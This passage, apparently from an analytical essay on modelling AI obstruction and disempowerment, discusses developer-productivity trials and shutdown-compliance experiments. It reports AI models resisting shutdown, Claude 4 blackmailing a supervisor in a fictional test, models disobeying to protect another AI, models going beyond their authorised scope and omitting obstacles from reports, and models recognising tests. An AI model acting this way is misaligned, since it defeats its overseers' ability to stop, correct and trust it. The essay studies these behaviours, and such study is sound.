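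Backward induction also requires a payoff function for the AI, and nobody has shown that trained language models have one that stays the same across situations. It therefore makes sense to measure obstruction before predicting moves.

### A trial with AI and without it

The most direct way to compare "on" with "off" is a randomised trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

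Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In Turner's terms, the trial estimated the point on the attainable-utility landscape for one goal, finishing the task quickly. The AI tools of early 2025 failed the strict non-obstruction test for that goal.

The slowdown came from how the programmers used the extra option of AI, which is what pol describes. They hadn't lost any options, because those who could use AI were also free to ignore it. Anyone who always knew when it would help would have been at least as fast with it as without it. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. A modeller who relied on any of these estimates would have wrongly expected AI to speed the programmers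 up.

The result applies to those tools and to people who knew their projects very well. In August 2025, METR, the research organisation behind the trial, began a follow-up with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

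METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks for that reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made people choosier too. A participant's account of the earlier trial, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, describes holding back important or daunting tasks even then. The more people rely on an AI, the harder it becomes to find anyone willing to work without it, and so to measure what happens after "off".

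### What one point leaves out

Besides speed, a programmer may want good code, or want to still understand the project in a year. Some participants in the follow-up told METR that AI changed the quality of their work and the kinds of task they attempted. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and the value of the work separately in a survey it published in May. In a trial of the town's AI, experimenters could ask a few hundred mayors to write down what they want for their plots, then compare "on" with "off" among those with the same goal. The mayors would have to write down their goals before they meet the AI, in case it changes their minds.

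Even for one goal, an average can hide losses on some tasks. If AI made half the tasks 20% faster and the other half 20% slower, the average effect would be about zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates gains of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers, compared with about 6% overall. One of its combined estimates is 20%, but this uses inputs chosen to favour large gains, to see how much selection might matter.

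The trials also ended when the programmer finished the task, so they didn't measure whether people could later change the AI's work or give up the tool without falling behind. In such a trial, "off" means a few hours without AI for someone who can use it again the next day. That is the right baseline for deciding whether to use AI on a task, but it can't show how people would have fared if AI tools had never reached their profession.

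Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If each task has a chance *r* of disaster, *n* tasks all go well with probability (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*, which is above 5% when *r* is below about 3/*n*. So even if 120 tasks with AI produced no disaster, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. Losses small enough to matter for the 2% margin are also hard to detect. The interval in the 2025 trial extends about 18 points either side of the estimate. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, narrowing it to 2 points either side would take roughly 21,000 tasks.

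### How AI systems respond to a request to stop

Testers can estimate an AI's policy at one decision point by putting the AI there many times. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

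Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

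A much larger set of tests followed in October 2026. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI systems doing programming work and examined how the systems responded. It tested seven American and Chinese models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator. Overall, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one collection, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on the third, Terminal-Bench 2.

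The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2. The last column comes from separate runs in which Biyani and colleagues hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files that the AI would read while working.

| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
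| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini looks obedient in the middle columns, but anyone who could edit a file could probably have stopped it. If an AI can't tell its operator's requests from a stranger's, the two are in the same information set. The signature check lets the AI tell them apart.

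Compliance also varied with the kind of work. Qwen failed to comply in only 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of software repairs, and in 6.1% on SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions with real developers. The three collections used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the kind of work may not explain the whole difference.

These tests begin when the request arrives, so, as Biyani and colleagues point out, an AI that manipulated its operator into never making the request would get a perfect score. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* also recounts, examined that earlier stage. Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

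### A wish to survive, or confusion about instructions?

Researchers disagree about why the models in the maths experiment kept going. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the instructions were unclear. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they gave three leading models a stronger shutdown instruction that also explained how to comply, by continuing to ask for the next problem. Resistance disappeared, as it also did when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is when a wish to survive should have been strongest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the experiment covered a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance left after clear instructions came from Grok 4.

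This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models, but it is less reassuring about what they will do to finish a task. Safety researchers worry that an AI will avoid being switched off because shutdown gets in the way of nearly any task, and an AI that avoids shutdown because it has maths problems to solve is acting on that reasoning. People can write an instruction about shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful action that might help an AI finish its task. Still, if one clear sentence reliably changes an AI's priorities, people have a good deal of control over what it pursues.

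The reasons models gave in the *ShutdownMod* tests fit a mixture of explanations. On Terminal-Bench 2, the AI called the request suspicious in 39% of the responses that failed to comply, and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the AI had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender can't easily explain them. That is fewer than 200 cases in 21,000 tests, and some were probably slips, because the AI agreed to stop but selected "postpone". An automatic system sorted the responses by stated reason, and Biyani and colleagues don't claim that the stated reasons were the real ones.

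Neither explanation fits another 2026 result very well. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from two Californian universities in which seven models received a task that would lead to another AI being shut down. All seven disobeyed their instructions in order to protect that AI. Their own survival wasn't at stake, and protecting the other AI meant not doing the task.

The AI's motive doesn't affect the obstruction test, but it matters a great deal for predicting moves. Suppose a modeller assumes that Grok 4 resists with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* is how much more it values finishing the maths than stopping. A resistance rate of 72% gives *d* = 0.94, and a rate of 2% gives *d* = −3.89. The AI and the maths are the same in both cases, but changing the wording of the instructions reverses the preference. The goal "do whatever the instructions rank highest" might fit both results,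 but to predict anything with it, the modeller would have to know how the AI will interpret instructions it hasn't seen yet.

### When two tests disagree

Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, depend heavily on the test. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they would go beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in simulated cybersecurity work. Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of those runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

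Both results can be correct, because a policy covers every decision point and each test samples only a few. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so 29.2% isn't an estimate for the product people use. It also noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

That possibility affects all such tests. If an AI can tell a test from real use, the two belong to different information sets, and it can follow one policy in tests and another in real use. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average score was about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmark collections and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that genuine transcripts received. Replaying real conversations therefore seems to make a test harder to recognise, although an AI under test may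 notice things that the two judges missed.

### Which branch did GPT-6.1 Astra match?

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it reported its work to the user. In testing, it sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits.

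Suppose the mayor asks the town's AI to apply for the hospital money. It applies, but it also books a surveyor she hasn't approved, and its report mentions only the application. The closest branch is "disempower", because the AI made a decision that was hers to make. For the same reason, it didn't hand over control. It didn't take over either, because she still chooses the building. The disempowerment is mild if she can cancel the surveyor and serious if she can't. The incomplete report makes it worse, because she can't cancel a booking she doesn't know about.

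The town tree has no "ask first" move, so the modeller would have to add one to represent the case properly, along with an information set for a mayor who can't tell an honest report from an incomplete one. The published accounts don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra had a goal of its own. Too much persistence at the user's task would explain the behaviour they describe. A separate incident on 20 September, in which an AI in training got around a block on internet access, isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra because it involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

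The baseline also needs to be chosen carefully. OpenAI's customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so for them "off" meant keeping that older model. The company's staff had already run the new model to test it, so their decision to switch it on comes earlier in the game tree than the public's.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In a game tree, cutting off access removes some of the AI's moves without changing its goals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra omits obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, and that OpenAI is investigating why. The new model also showed more signs of recognising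 tests. The blogger thezvi concludes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that people should expect later versions to recognise tests every time unless OpenAI changes course. If that happens, good test results will become weaker evidence of how the AI behaves in real use.

### A checklist for claims of safety or danger

Imagine that a supplier offers the town a planning AI. It obeyed every request to stop in 1,000 test sessions, and mayors who used it finished their plans 20% sooner, so the supplier calls it safe. A critic draws a game tree in which the AI has the computing goal and signs the data centre contract, and calls it dangerous. The 1,000 sessions don't rule out one refusal in every 333 requests, and the tree doesn't establish that the AI has the computing goal. The town could put these questions to both of them:

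| Check | To the supplier | To the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Did the other mayors plan without AI, or with an older system? | Would the town really keep all its options if it left the AI off? |
| Goal set | Did any of the mayors want a park? | Does the harm fall on goals that people in the town actually have? |
| Human skill | Would a busy mayor read the AI's reports as closely as the testers did? | Would the mayor really fail to notice the contract in time? |
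| Omitted moves | Can the AI sign contracts in service that it couldn't sign in the tests? | Could the AI ask first, or could the council cancel the contract? |
| Source of the AI's payoffs | Does the AI's behaviour show that it shares the mayor's goal, or is that only the design brief? | Does any test point to the computing goal, or is it an assumption? |
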